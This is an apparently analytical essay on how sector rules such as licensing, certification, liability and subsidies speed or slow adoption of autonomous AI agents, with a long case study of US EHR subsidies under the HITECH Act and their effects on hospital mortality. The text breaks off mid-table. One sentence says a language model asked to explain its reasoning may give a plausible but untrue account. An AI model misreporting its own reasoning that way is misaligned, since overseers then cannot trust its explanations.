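# Sector Regulation as a Rate Limiter on Autonomous AI Deployment

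## How sector rules change the speed of AI adoption

Sector regulation is the set of rules for one line of work, such as medicine, banking or road transport. A company generally cannot sell a heart monitor, open a bank or put a new model of car on the road until it has satisfied a public authority, and most of these rules are older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). A sector's compliance regime consists of the approvals, licences, certificates, payment conditions and liability rules that a product or its user must satisfy. A firm that wants software to take over decisions in a hospital or a bank has to meet its requirements first, so the regime affects how soon the software comes into use and what people use in the meantime.

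In 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public to name federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" the development and use of AI (*Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). EPIC, a privacy campaign group, rejected the premise, arguing that existing laws are a necessary protection for the people whom AI affects. Both assume that the rules matter. Whether the rules speed or slow adoption, and by how much, depends on distinctions that the debate often blurs.

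### The basic terms

An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task and acts on the result without a person approving each step. Bressman (2026) describes one in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. Under an agreement with the state, software from Doctronic renews patients' prescriptions by itself. A program that marks a suspicious spot on a scan for a radiologist is not an agent in this sense, since the radiologist still decides what to do. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* makes a similar distinction between a static model, which gives a single output for a human to review, and an agent, which starts a sequence of actions that may run for hours or days and changes course based on intermediate results.

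Friction is the time, cost or uncertainty that a rule adds before anyone can use a system. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, Miller and Tucker (2009) found that US hospitals were less likely to adopt electronic health records (EHRs), the software for keeping patients' records and entering orders, in states with privacy rules. Adoption was 20% to 30% lower in those states, according to Silva (2009), who covered the research for the medical trade press. In states that dropped some of their rules, adoption rose by 21% around the time of the change, compared with 11% in states that kept them. Privacy rules might have encouraged hospitals to buy EHRs by reassuring patients, but they might also have removed the benefit of exchanging records easily.

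A rate limiter is the factor that, at a given time, holds adoption below the speed it would otherwise reach. A rule can add friction without being the rate limiter if something else holds adoption back more. Alon Bergman points out in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that when AI only helps existing clinicians do more, the supply of clinicians limits how much it can add. In a clinic where a doctor must sign off on every result, for example, the doctor's hours are the rate limiter. A faster model would change little there, and a regulator who halved the software's approval time would not speed up adoption.

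The safety margin is the harm that people avoid because someone tested, changed or withheld a system during the time that friction added. Bergman uses the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a dangerous reaction to infection, to show that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good performance on a particular hospital's patients. If a hospital must first test the program on its own patients and then leaves it off because it misses too many cases, the safety margin is the harm those misses would have caused. If nobody tests or changes anything during a delay, the safety margin is only the harm the system would have done in that time.

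Risk displacement is harm that arises because a rule in one place sends activity to a place with weaker rules. Air travel offers a clear example. American airlines let a child under two travel on a parent's lap, and safety bodies have long wanted to require a separate child seat. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) explains why the agency declined. An extra ticket would raise the average family's costs by 45%, and the agency estimated that about 14% of these families would drive instead. Over ten years they would drive an extra 6.4 billion vehicle miles, causing 72 more road deaths at a rate of 11.3 per billion miles. The agency expected the seats to save at most one infant in the air over the same period.

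### What a regulator can do to the speed

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *HHS Announces Request for Information to Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists regulation, reimbursement, and research and development as tools the department could use to bring AI into clinical care. Across sectors, the full list is somewhat longer, and nearly every tool on it can either speed up or slow down adoption.

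Requiring approval before sale is the bluntest sector rule, because companies cannot lawfully sell a product until the authority agrees. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software, before companies may sell them. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) count more than 1,000 AI tools that the FDA has cleared, mostly for narrow and well-defined tasks. Approval can also save time if the authority publishes its requirements in advance. For example, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act will presume that developers comply if they meet official standards, once those standards exist.

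Professional licensing delays AI adoption wherever the law reserves an act, such as prescribing, for a licensed human. It would hasten adoption if legislators opened the licence to software, as several proposals would do. A bill before Congress in 2025, the Healthy Technology Act, would have let AI systems prescribe without human sign-off. Bergman and two co-authors propose a slower route, in which an AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, then complete a supervised period like a doctor's residency. It would then receive a licence for a limited scope, renewable every year or two. By contrast, the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would require a super-majority vote for any rule that narrows what AI may do.

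Certification is a test against a published standard. A company can usually sell a product without it, but customers who buy an uncertified product are then at a disadvantage. American hospitals, for instance, need certified electronic health record software to earn federal subsidies or avoid penalties from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Testing takes the maker time, but it can save time for a hospital, which no longer has to check the basics itself. It saves more if one certificate replaces many. A proposal by Bressman and co-authors, reported by Penn LDI, would keep assessment before sale with the FDA, so that developers need not apply to 50 state licensing authorities. Bergman wants federal certification to bind the states, which in 2026 were considering more than 250 bills that affect AI.

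A legal product can still stall if insurers won't pay for it. When no insurer covers a consultation carried out by software, the clinic has to find the money elsewhere, and many will not try. Where an insurer does pay, adoption can outpace everything else. The Cicero Institute's bill would write billing codes, liability terms and insurance terms into law, on the argument that investors need this certainty before they commit capital. The Institute is an advocate, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that uncertainty about future rules also slows adoption.

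Liability rules decide who pays after harm, and the threat of liability alone can slow an industry down. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Patents measure invention rather than use, so this is only indirect evidence about adoption. For AI, the effect depends largely on who is liable. Bressman and co-authors set out a licensing scheme, summarised by Penn LDI, in which the supervising clinician and the institution are liable for a system with a restricted licence, and the developer becomes liable as autonomy rises. Hospitals would presumably favour this more than developers would. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest that insurers could base premiums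 on how independently an agent operates, which would turn a legal risk into a known cost.

The simplest way to speed up adoption is to subsidize it, and the best-known American example in health care is federal funding for electronic health records (EHRs). A tax on use slows adoption. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) calculates that the tax in each sector should equal the expected harm to society minus the part of that harm the firm would bear itself.

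A state can also waive specific rules for one company for a limited time if the company accepts conditions and monitoring. This arrangement is called a regulatory sandbox, and Doctronic has such an agreement with Utah.

### Why an agent strains rules written for a tool

Most sector rules date from a time when machines were tools for qualified people. The Office of Science and Technology Policy lists five assumptions that follow from this: a human can explain each decision; legal responsibility rests with a human or an identifiable point in an organisation; someone oversees the process and can intervene; data is reused on a smaller scale than AI systems reuse it; and the product stays the same after it is tested, so one test is enough.

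Regulators normally hold someone responsible on the understanding that this person knew the risk and could control it. The user of an AI agent may have neither the knowledge nor the control. Reed and colleagues separate goal autonomy, which the user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the user hands over to the agent. For example, a clinic tells the software to keep a patient's prescriptions current, and the software determines the steps, calls other programs and carries the steps out. Asking the system afterwards to explain its reasoning does not help much, because a language model will produce a plausible account that may not be true.

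The problem gets worse when several companies are involved. One company trains the underlying model, another adapts it for hospitals, a third may add plug-ins, and the hospital uses the result. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not the ward where it is used, and the hospital staff who know the ward may never hear about those weaknesses. Device rules fit a narrow product with a single manufacturer, as Bressman and co-authors note, and here it is unclear which company should submit the application.

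*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes human approval as the prevailing arrangement, with licensed professionals accountable for the diagnostic and treatment decisions they approve. If a professional has to approve every step, the system is no longer an autonomous agent and most of the labour saving is lost. Approving everything without looking keeps the saving but provides no real check, and Reed and colleagues regard this rubber-stamping as a clear risk in practice.

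How much a rule slows adoption depends on what it prescribes. Some rules prescribe an outcome and leave the method open, and these still work fairly well when decisions are automated. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because whoever deploys a system is responsible for its output. Such a rule does not delay deployment, though it may deter a cautious firm. Other rules require the operator to be a person, which an AI agent cannot satisfy however well it performs in testing. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a think tank that favours light regulation, gives pilot certification and the federal standards for vehicle controls as examples. The delay may be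 short if an agency can waive the requirement, but if the requirement is in a statute, the delay lasts until the legislature acts.

### Four views of what delay does

The argument for slow adoption is that it gives people time to learn whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman model a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous and that some sectors will be unable to abandon once they adopt it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best to start with the least dangerous sectors and add the others as confidence grows. In their example, there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, it takes an average of 20 years to appear if it is, and an adopting sector has a 50% chance of being unable to stop using the technology. The best path to full adoption then takes about 40 years, or nearly 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology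 would also do more damage. Private firms adopt faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors can therefore be better than having no rule.

The conclusion depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and say that they do so mostly for simplicity. Gans assumes that harm is discovered only through use, and reaches the opposite conclusion. Let *b* be the benefit of use per period, *d* the damage a harmful technology does, µ the chance that it is harmful, and δ the weight of the next period relative to this one. If society adopts fully now and can withdraw after bad news, the expected payoff is *b* − µ*d* + δ(1 − µ)*b*. With invented values of *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9, a planner who ignored learning would adopt only if µ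 were below 25%, while one who accounted for learning through use should adopt up to about 39%. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints the general cut-off with a wrong sign, which would give 61%.) Gans also finds that when adoption is irreversible, starting with partial adoption can be best. Real sectors probably involve both kinds of learning. For example, an examination can reveal ignorance of drug interactions before any patient is involved, but a badly timed handover to the night shift will show up only on a ward.

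Another view is that delay moves risk elsewhere. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that overregulation can lead firms to shift activity to less regulated jurisdictions, or to design around the rules in ways that keep the risk and make it harder to see. Customers can also move, as the families with infants would have done. The regulator's figures will then look good because the harm happens outside its sector. This view fails where people have no easy substitute, or where the substitute is about as safe as what they left.

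Delay may also do harm when nobody moves elsewhere. Bergman describes a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians, whose patients wait weeks or drive for hours. Bergman argues that helping the remaining doctors work faster cannot close a national shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, and that only software that handles a defined share of care with little or no supervision adds real capacity. For these patients, the alternative to the agent is often no care, so comparing the agent with a good doctor makes the status quo look better than it is. Bergman still accepts some delay, because Bergman wants agents to go through examinations and a supervised period first.

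The last view is that obstacles other than rules hold adoption back. Silva reported that privacy advocates responded to Miller and Tucker's results by saying hospitals were slow to buy electronic records because of the cost. The gap between states that changed their laws and states that did not suggests that cost was not the only cause, but adoption was rising in both groups, so the law was not the only cause either. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, in a document written to find regulatory barriers, includes a category for other obstacles: unready staff, weak institutions, cultural resistance, and agencies that do not know they have the power to grant exceptions. If such obstacles are the rate limiter, repealing a rule will not speed adoption much or reduce safety much. The natural test is to compare the use of agents across sectors with heavier and lighter rules.

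### Adding up the harm

These views differ about quantities, which a small calculation with invented figures can identify. Suppose that people need 10,000 tasks done, such as prescription renewals. An autonomous agent causes 2 harms per 1,000 tasks, present practice with a clinician causes 1, and an unregulated substitute, perhaps a website that asks no questions, causes 5.

Without a rule, the agent does all 10,000 tasks and causes 20 harms. If a regulator bars the agent and everyone stays with present practice, there are 10 harms, so the rule prevents 10. If a share *s* of the tasks goes to the substitute instead, the total is 10,000 × [(1 − *s*) × 0.001 + *s* × 0.005], or 10 + 40*s*. This reaches 20 when *s* is 25%, and above that share the rule causes more harm than it prevents. In general, with harm rates *a* for the agent, *p* for present practice and *u* for the substitute, the break-even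 share is (*a* − *p*) / (*u* − *p*), provided that the agent is more harmful than present practice and less harmful than the substitute.

If present practice causes 3 harms per 1,000, the total under the rule is 30 + 20*s*. That exceeds 20 even when *s* is 0, so the rule does harm at any *s*.

| Share of tasks that moves to the substitute | Harms under the rule if present practice causes 1 per 1,000 | Harms under the rule if present practice causes 3 per 1,000 |
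|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 30 |
| 10% | 14 | 32 |
| 25% | 20 | 35 |
| 50% | 30 | 40 |
| No rule: the agent does every task | 20 | 20 |

The same calculation can include people who go without. Suppose 10% of the tasks go to the substitute website, another 20% are not done at all, and undone tasks cause 4 harms per 1,000. The remaining 7,000 tasks cause 7 harms, the substitute 5 and the undone tasks 8. The total is again 20, so the rule no longer reduces harm, even though only 10% of the tasks moved to the website.

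Learning during the delay can lower the agent's own harm rate. Suppose the rule lasts a year, 10,000 tasks come up every year, and half of them go to the substitute, so that the year of delay causes 10 extra harms. If testing in that year lowers the agent's rate from 2 harms per 1,000 tasks to 1.5, it prevents 5 harms in each later year and offsets the harm from the delay after two years. This benefit counts only if ordinary use would not have produced the improvement just as soon, which is Gans's objection in another form.

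Newman, Johnston and Grossman did this kind of calculation for a real rule in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (2003). The rule would end the exemption that lets infants fly on a parent's lap. Opponents of the exemption argued that nobody could know how many families would drive instead, and the National Transportation Safety Board thought the aviation agency's estimates were too high. Instead of estimating that number, the researchers calculated how many families would have to switch to driving for the rule to cause a net loss of life. They started from 6.5 million infant boardings a year and 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings, which gives about 1.8 infant deaths a year if infants run the average risk. About 30% of deaths occur in crashes with survivors, and after allowing for how much a seat helps in those, they estimated that the rule would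 prevent 0.4 deaths a year. Deaths from the extra driving would exceed that if more than 5.4% of families switched, well below the 14% that the aviation agency later assumed. But the threshold depends heavily on assumptions about the driving. It rises to about 13% if the average diverted trip is shorter, and drops to about 1% if these parents drive no more safely than other people.

To use the method on an AI rule, someone has to measure the following:

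- the harm rate of the agent in real use, and of present practice on the same tasks, with the same definition of harm and some weight for severity;
- the harm rate of whatever people turn to instead, and of going without;
- the share of tasks that goes to each of these because of the rule;
- the number of tasks that the agent would really have taken over without the rule, which may be few if cost or staffing is the rate limiter;
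- the length of the delay, and how far the agent's harm rate falls because of what people do during it.

Agents and clinicians leave records that an auditor can compare. An unregulated substitute's harm rate and the share of people who turn to it are harder to get, because a business outside the rules usually doesn't have to report either figure.

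## How subsidies spread electronic health records

American hospitals bought electronic health records (EHRs) slowly until 2009, then quickly once the federal government offered to pay. Besides replacing the paper chart, the software can warn of an allergy before a doctor's order reaches the pharmacy. Researchers who survey hospitals call an EHR "basic" if staff can use it for ten functions: recording personal details, doctors' notes, nursing assessments, medical problems, medicines and discharge summaries; looking up laboratory, radiology and other test results; and ordering medicines.

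Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, put the cost of installing and running an electronic records system at $10 million or more for an average-sized hospital. A hospital could not easily earn that back, because much of the benefit went to others. When a doctor sees a recent blood test in the record and does not repeat it, for example, the insurer often keeps the saving. Better care also brings a hospital few extra patients. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act* (2009), adds that the systems could not exchange data with one another. Miller and Tucker found that state privacy rules also slowed adoption.

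Hospitals may also have had good reason to wait. Several studies had found savings that were modest relative to the price, and the products were still improving. A subsidy corrects a market failure if hospitals held back because insurers took the gains, but it leads them to buy too early if they were waiting because the software was not yet worth buying.

### The HITECH Act step by step

Congress passed the HITECH Act in February 2009 as part of that year's economic stimulus law. Its subsidies for electronic health records came through Medicare and through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to the American Hospital Association (2016), acute-care hospitals and "critical access" hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, could draw on both. Cancer and children's hospitals could get only Medicaid money, and rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric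 hospitals could get neither. Doctors and some other professionals could get much smaller sums through a parallel scheme.

The Act paid only hospitals that had certified software. The White House had set up a federal office for health information technology in 2004, and that office was writing standards and the criteria for certifying products against them before the Act passed. Once payments depended on certification, a vendor that wanted hospital customers had little choice but to get its product certified.

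The hospital also had to show "meaningful use" of the software, which regulators defined in stages. Stage 1 dealt mostly with capturing and sharing data. Hospitals had fourteen core objectives and chose others from a menu of ten. For example, doctors had to enter medication orders by computer for more than 30% of patients taking medicines. Wolf, Harvell and Jha (2012), in *Hospitals Ineligible For Federal Meaningful-Use Incentives Have Dismally Low Rates Of Adoption*, matched twelve of the objectives to a 2009 survey and found that only 2.1% of ordinary acute-care hospitals could meet all twelve.

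Stage 2 raised the threshold for computer entry to 60% of medication orders. Regulators later trimmed the requirements to create "Modified Stage 2", for which ForwardHealth, Wisconsin's Medicaid programme, lists ten objectives for doctors. Hospitals had to meet every objective in a stage to earn the payment for it. By April 2018, 4,647 hospitals had received Medicare payments for Stage 1 and 3,480 for Stage 2.

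According to Dranove and colleagues, Medicare calculated a hospital's first payment by starting from $2 million, adding $200 for each patient discharged from the 1,150th to the 23,000th, and multiplying the result by Medicare's share of the hospital's inpatient days. For a hospital with 10,000 discharges and a Medicare share of 40%, the base amount would be about $3.77 million and the first payment about $1.5 million. The hospital would then receive 75%, 50% and 25% of the first payment in the next three years, for a total of about $3.8 million over four years.

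Medicaid used a similar formula, but most hospitals qualified only if at least 10% of their patients were on Medicaid. Its conditions were easier in the first year, when a provider only had to adopt, install or upgrade a certified system. By October 2018, Medicaid had paid providers $7.2 billion for taking those steps and $5.9 billion for meaningful use, according to *Medicaid Incentive Payments* (2018) by the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. More than half of the Medicaid money therefore didn't depend on how providers used the software.

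Medicare then added penalties. From 1 October 2014, according to CMS, it paid less to eligible hospitals that were not meaningful users of electronic health records. Hospitals that dealt only with Medicaid were exempt. Avalere Health's *CMS Releases FY 2015 IPPS Proposed Rule* puts the first penalty at a quarter of the annual increase in Medicare's rates. The penalty later rose to three quarters. Penalties and subsidies briefly overlapped, because a hospital could start earning Medicare incentive payments as late as 2015, though it received less if it started after 2013.

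### What the programme cost

By October 2018, Medicare had paid $24.82 billion and Medicaid $13.12 billion, or $37.95 billion in total, according to CMS's *Combined Medicare And Medicaid Payments by State* (2018). Other published totals range from about $21 billion to more than $38 billion because they count different things.

| Published total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $20.8 billion | 2009 forecast of the Act's effect on direct federal spending, after expected savings on care |
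| $20.9 billion | Payments to hospitals alone, through 2015 |
| $27 billion | Early ceiling for payments to hospitals and professionals |
| $30.0 billion | Forecast for the January 2009 bill, bonuses minus penalties |
| $32.7 billion | The same forecast for the law that Congress passed |
| $37.95 billion | Medicare and Medicaid payments to October 2018 |
| $38.15 billion | Payments to April 2018, including private Medicare plans |

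The $27 billion figure has stayed in use the longest. The American Hospital Association (2017) still used it, although payments for 2011 to 2015 alone had reached $35.9 billion. CMS's *EHR Incentive Program* (2018) gives the highest total, including $475 million for Medicare Advantage organisations, the private insurers that run Medicare plans. That total is not final, because CMS's *2020/2021 Program Requirements Medicaid* let states continue Medicaid payments until the end of 2021.

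### How much of the rise came from the subsidy

Adoption rose steeply after 2009, but it had been rising before. To separate the law's effect from this trend, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals eligible for the subsidies with hospitals that were not, in a 2017 study in *Health Affairs*. Healthcare Innovation's *MU Program Led to Spike in Hospitals' EHR Adoption Rates* (2017) describes the method. The study used the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey for 2008 to 2015, which had more than 25,000 responses. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* gives the sample as 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals. The study counted a hospital as an adopter if it had all ten basic functions in at least one clinical unit.

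Before the payments, from 2008 to 2010, adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year. From 2011 to 2015 it rose by 14.2 points a year. Among ineligible hospitals the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the second change from the first:

(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 11.0 − 3.2 = 7.8 percentage points a year

The published figure is 7.9 points a year, presumably because the researchers subtracted before rounding. Over five years, that adds up to about 40 points. Adoption among eligible hospitals was 15% in 2010, so a rise of 14.2 points a year would take it to 86% in 2015. Without the 7.9 points a year, it would have reached about 46%. On this estimate, the HITECH Act accounts for a little more than half of the rise.

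The subtraction is valid only if, without the law, growth among eligible hospitals would have picked up by 3.2 points, as it did among the others. There are reasons to doubt that. Wolf and colleagues found that more than 80% of rehabilitation and long-term acute-care hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, against about half of ordinary acute-care hospitals. Most were for-profit, compared with 16% of the ordinary acute-care group. They also answered the survey less often, and experts had drawn up the list of ten functions with acute care in mind.

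The groups also started at different levels. In 2009, 12% of acute-care hospitals had at least a basic EHR, compared with 6% of long-term acute-care hospitals, 4% of rehabilitation hospitals and 2% of psychiatric hospitals. New technology often spreads slowly at first and then faster, so adoption at acute-care hospitals might have been about to speed up anyway. The comparison also depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR adoption gap between MU eligible, non-eligible hospitals 'growing'* reports that adoption among eligible hospitals rose fivefold, from 11.8% in 2009 to 58.5% in 2013. A group that started at 4% and also grew fivefold would have gained only 16 points, and subtracting that from the eligible hospitals' gain would attribute the difference to the law.

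The subsidy could also have affected the hospitals that did not get it. If vendors first served hospitals with a federal deadline, ineligible hospitals would have waited longer, and the estimate would be too high. If hospital chains bought one system for all their sites, some ineligible hospitals would have gained from the subsidy, and the estimate would be too low. Healthcare Innovation quotes Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledging that the comparison group was imperfect and that a national programme left them no better one. They also could not separate the effect of the payments from the effects of certification or the advice centres the Act funded.

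Dranove and colleagues compared independent acute-care hospitals with one another, rather than with ineligible hospitals, to see whether those that could expect more money relative to their operating costs adopted sooner. They also measured adoption differently, counting a hospital once it had signed a contract for either of two advanced functions, notes that doctors write on the computer or computerised ordering. By that measure, adoption rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011, and the researchers estimated that it would have reached 67% without the payments. By this estimate, the payments explain 10 of the 29 percentage points, and adoption would have reached 77% by 2013 without them.

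On those figures the programme was expensive, because it also paid hospitals that already had a system or would have adopted one anyway. The average payment to an adopting hospital was $6.2 million. Of every 100 hospitals, 77 qualified for payment but only 10 adopted because of it, so each extra adopter cost about $6.2 million × 77 / 10, or $48 million.

For the Act as a whole, the estimate of 10 extra adopters per 100 hospitals is probably too low, so the cost of $48 million for each is probably too high. The data end in 2011, the first year of payments and well before the penalties. The method also detects only how hospitals responded to differences in payment size, so the 67% includes the effect of anything that pushed all hospitals equally, such as the prospect of penalties. The best estimate is that the payments raised a hospital's yearly chance of adopting by about 70%, but the true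 figure could be as low as 22%.

Both studies suggest that the Act brought forward purchases that many hospitals would have made later. The Congressional Budget Office (2009) had also assumed this, expecting near-universal adoption within 25 years even if Congress did nothing. In its table *Estimated Effect on Direct Spending and Revenues of Title IV*, it forecast that 70% of hospitals would adopt electronic health records by 2019 under the final law, compared with 45% under the old law.

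### The dispute over the 9% baseline

Accounts of the programme's success usually start from the finding that only 9% of American hospitals had a basic EHR in 2008, which Jha and co-authors published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. In *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*, Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020) re-examined the same survey and concluded that 9% was the lowest reasonable estimate from it.

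Only about 9% of hospitals counted as having a basic EHR, because a hospital needed all ten functions to qualify. Another 28% had eight or nine but were counted the same as hospitals that kept everything on paper. The typical hospital had six. After allowing for hospitals' mistakes in filling in the survey, Everson and colleagues found that up to 30% might have had a basic EHR. In a separate survey that asked hospitals whether they had an EHR, 17% said they had fully installed one and 73% had at least started. Politicians and newspapers often dropped the word "basic", which left the impression that 91% of hospitals worked on paper.

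Later figures made the rise look even steeper because the measure changed. One widely read chart showed adoption going from 9% in 2008 to 72% in 2011, but the 72% was the share of hospitals with a certified EHR. By the original ten-function test, the 2011 figure was 28%.

The same caution applies to the latest national figures, which run to 2021. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* reports that EHR adoption rose between 2008 and 2021 by 87 percentage points among hospitals and 61 points among office-based doctors. Adding these increases to the usual baselines of 9% and 17% puts adoption at about 96% for hospitals and 78% for doctors. The series switches to counting certified EHRs in 2014, which makes the size of the rise unreliable, though the 2021 levels are sound.

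Adler-Milstein and Jha used the ten-function test throughout, so the switch does not affect their result, but the test's all-or-nothing threshold does. A hospital that bought its one missing function counted as a new adopter, just like a hospital that replaced all its paper. Wolf and colleagues found that every function was more common in eligible hospitals in 2009, so more of these hospitals were probably only one or two purchases away from meeting the threshold. The 7.9 points may therefore accurately reflect how many hospitals crossed the threshold but exaggerate how much software the subsidy bought.

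Everson and colleagues speculate that the 9% figure also shaped the law. If Congress had known how many hospitals were nearly finished, it might have directed more money to doctors' offices and to the hospitals furthest behind. As it was, participating hospitals received $3.3 million on average and participating doctors $31,000.

### How the rules acted as an accelerator

The compliance regime added friction, as such regimes usually do, by requiring vendors to pass a test and hospitals to document what they did. But for most hospitals the rate limiter was the lack of a financial reason to buy, and the regime supplied one, with a deadline. Adler-Milstein and Jha suspect that EHRs were already in many hospitals' long-term plans and that the payments gave them higher priority. The effect was especially large among for-profit hospitals, which fits that explanation.

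The same approach had less effect on doctors' offices. About 98% of eligible hospitals took part, compared with 60% of eligible office-based professionals, and earlier studies of outpatient care had found no effect of the Act on adoption. Adler-Milstein and Jha suggest that small practices lack the staff hospitals have to work through a complicated incentive scheme, and that the products for doctors' offices were less mature in 2009. Smaller payments may also have contributed.

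The programme's rewards shaped what hospitals bought. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* notes that hospitals adopted the functions that meaningful use required before more advanced ones. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* (2026) reports that some people called it a "check the box" programme because the required processes had little to do with how clinicians work. The article also blames the policy for failing to spread computerised ordering. That criticism is less convincing, because Stage 1 required computerised ordering, and Dranove and colleagues found that the payments increased adoption of advanced functions, including ordering. The complaint is stronger for things that the early requirements barely covered. Healthcare Dive reports that Adler-Milstein and Jha themselves wrote that the systems were still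 hard to use and poor at exchanging data, a problem that later federal rules tried to fix. Adoption rates also do not show whether patients were safer.

Vendors had a strong reason to put passing the test first, since a customer could lose millions of dollars if the product failed. This probably favoured large vendors. Certification costs about the same whether a company has ten customers or a thousand, and a hospital with a deadline would tend to choose a supplier that had already helped other hospitals qualify. Dranove and colleagues put the seven largest vendors' share of the market at 75% and warned that companies in such a concentrated market might have captured much of the subsidy by raising prices. But that figure dates from about 2012, soon after the payments began, and they give no earlier one, so the market may have been just as concentrated before the Act.

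The effect on providers outside the programme is clearer. Congress left out nursing homes and home health agencies as well as the three types of hospital, mainly because money was short and nobody knew whether they were ready. Adler-Milstein told Health Data Management that this proved "problematic", because one group of hospitals advanced and the other did not. The excluded providers also faced obstacles besides money. ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, lists the lack of certified vendors for their specialty among the barriers for mental health and addiction services. The gap also reduced the benefit that subsidised hospitals got from their investment. Nearly a third of Medicare patients who leave an acute-care hospital go on to a rehabilitation hospital or similar provider, and if that provider still uses paper records, the hospital cannot send it the patient's record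 electronically.

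## What fast adoption of health records did to patient safety

The subsidies led many hospitals to install EHRs years earlier than they otherwise would have. An EHR changes how doctors order drugs and how nurses learn of those orders, so a rushed installation could kill patients. But if the software prevents errors, a fast rollout would save lives sooner. Researchers have looked for both effects in death rates and in tests of the software. Two legal cases show how well federal certification kept faulty products out.

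### Death rates as hospitals added functions

The largest study of the rollout is by Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*. It covers 3,249 hospitals from 2008 to 2013 and, according to the John A. Hartford Foundation, which funded the research, patients aged 65 and over with 15 common conditions. The researchers counted the EHR functions each hospital had and compared that number with the share of patients who died within 30 days. They estimated three effects separately:

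- for each function a hospital already had at the start, its death rate was 0.11 percentage points higher;
- as those functions matured, the death rate fell by 0.09 points per function per year;
- for each function a hospital added during the study, the death rate fell by 0.21 points per year.

On these estimates, each function present at the start initially raised a hospital's death rate by 0.11 percentage points. This effect fell by 0.09 points a year, reaching zero after about 15 months and then becoming negative. A hospital that began with six functions would at first have had a death rate 0.66 points higher than a hospital with none, or six to seven more deaths per 1,000 patients. After five years, its rate would have been about two points lower than the other hospital's.

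Journalists took this to mean that deaths rise when a hospital goes digital and fall later. Rapaport (2018), in *Switch to Electronic Health Records Tied to Fewer Hospital Deaths*, for example, wrote that fatalities may first increase as the transition gets under way. The study is weak evidence for that initial rise. The 0.11 points come from comparing hospitals that already had the functions in 2008 with hospitals that did not, and Rapaport notes that many of the early adopters were academic hospitals. Those hospitals tend to attract sicker patients, and statistical adjustment may not remove the whole difference. For functions that hospitals added during the study, the estimate is a fall in deaths. The study could still have missed a rise that lasted only a few months, because a yearly rate would average it out.

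Causes other than software may also have contributed to the falls in death rates. A hospital that added five functions would have cut its death rate by about one percentage point every year, which is a large effect to attribute to record-keeping. Hospitals that were buying software may have been improving in other ways too. The gains were concentrated in small and non-teaching hospitals, and UCSF (2018) reports the researchers' explanation that larger and teaching hospitals already had quality programmes and so had less room to improve.

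Evidence from before the subsidies supports the same conclusion. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) followed 708 hospitals that adopted between 2000 and 2007, when they faced no federal deadline. Thirty-day mortality was about 0.18 percentage points lower in the two years after the year of adoption than in the two years before it. A meta-analysis, *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, found an average reduction in mortality of 5%, but it pools full record systems with single features such as alerts and telemedicine.

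### Two children's hospitals with the same software

National averages can hide a disaster at one hospital. Two children's hospitals that bought computerised ordering from the same vendor, Cerner, reported opposite results.

| | Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh | Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Start of computerised ordering | October 2002 | November 2007 |
| Patients studied | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | Nearly 100,000 discharges across the hospital |
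| Time studied after the start | 5 months | 18 months |
| Deaths | Rose from 2.80% to 6.57% | Fell by 20% |
| Ready-made sets of orders for common conditions | No working sets | 300 |
| Orders for the most urgent cases | Only by computer, after the child had arrived | On paper for critically ill premature babies, for the first six months |
| Speed of urgent treatment | Probably slower | Urgent drugs given 20% sooner |

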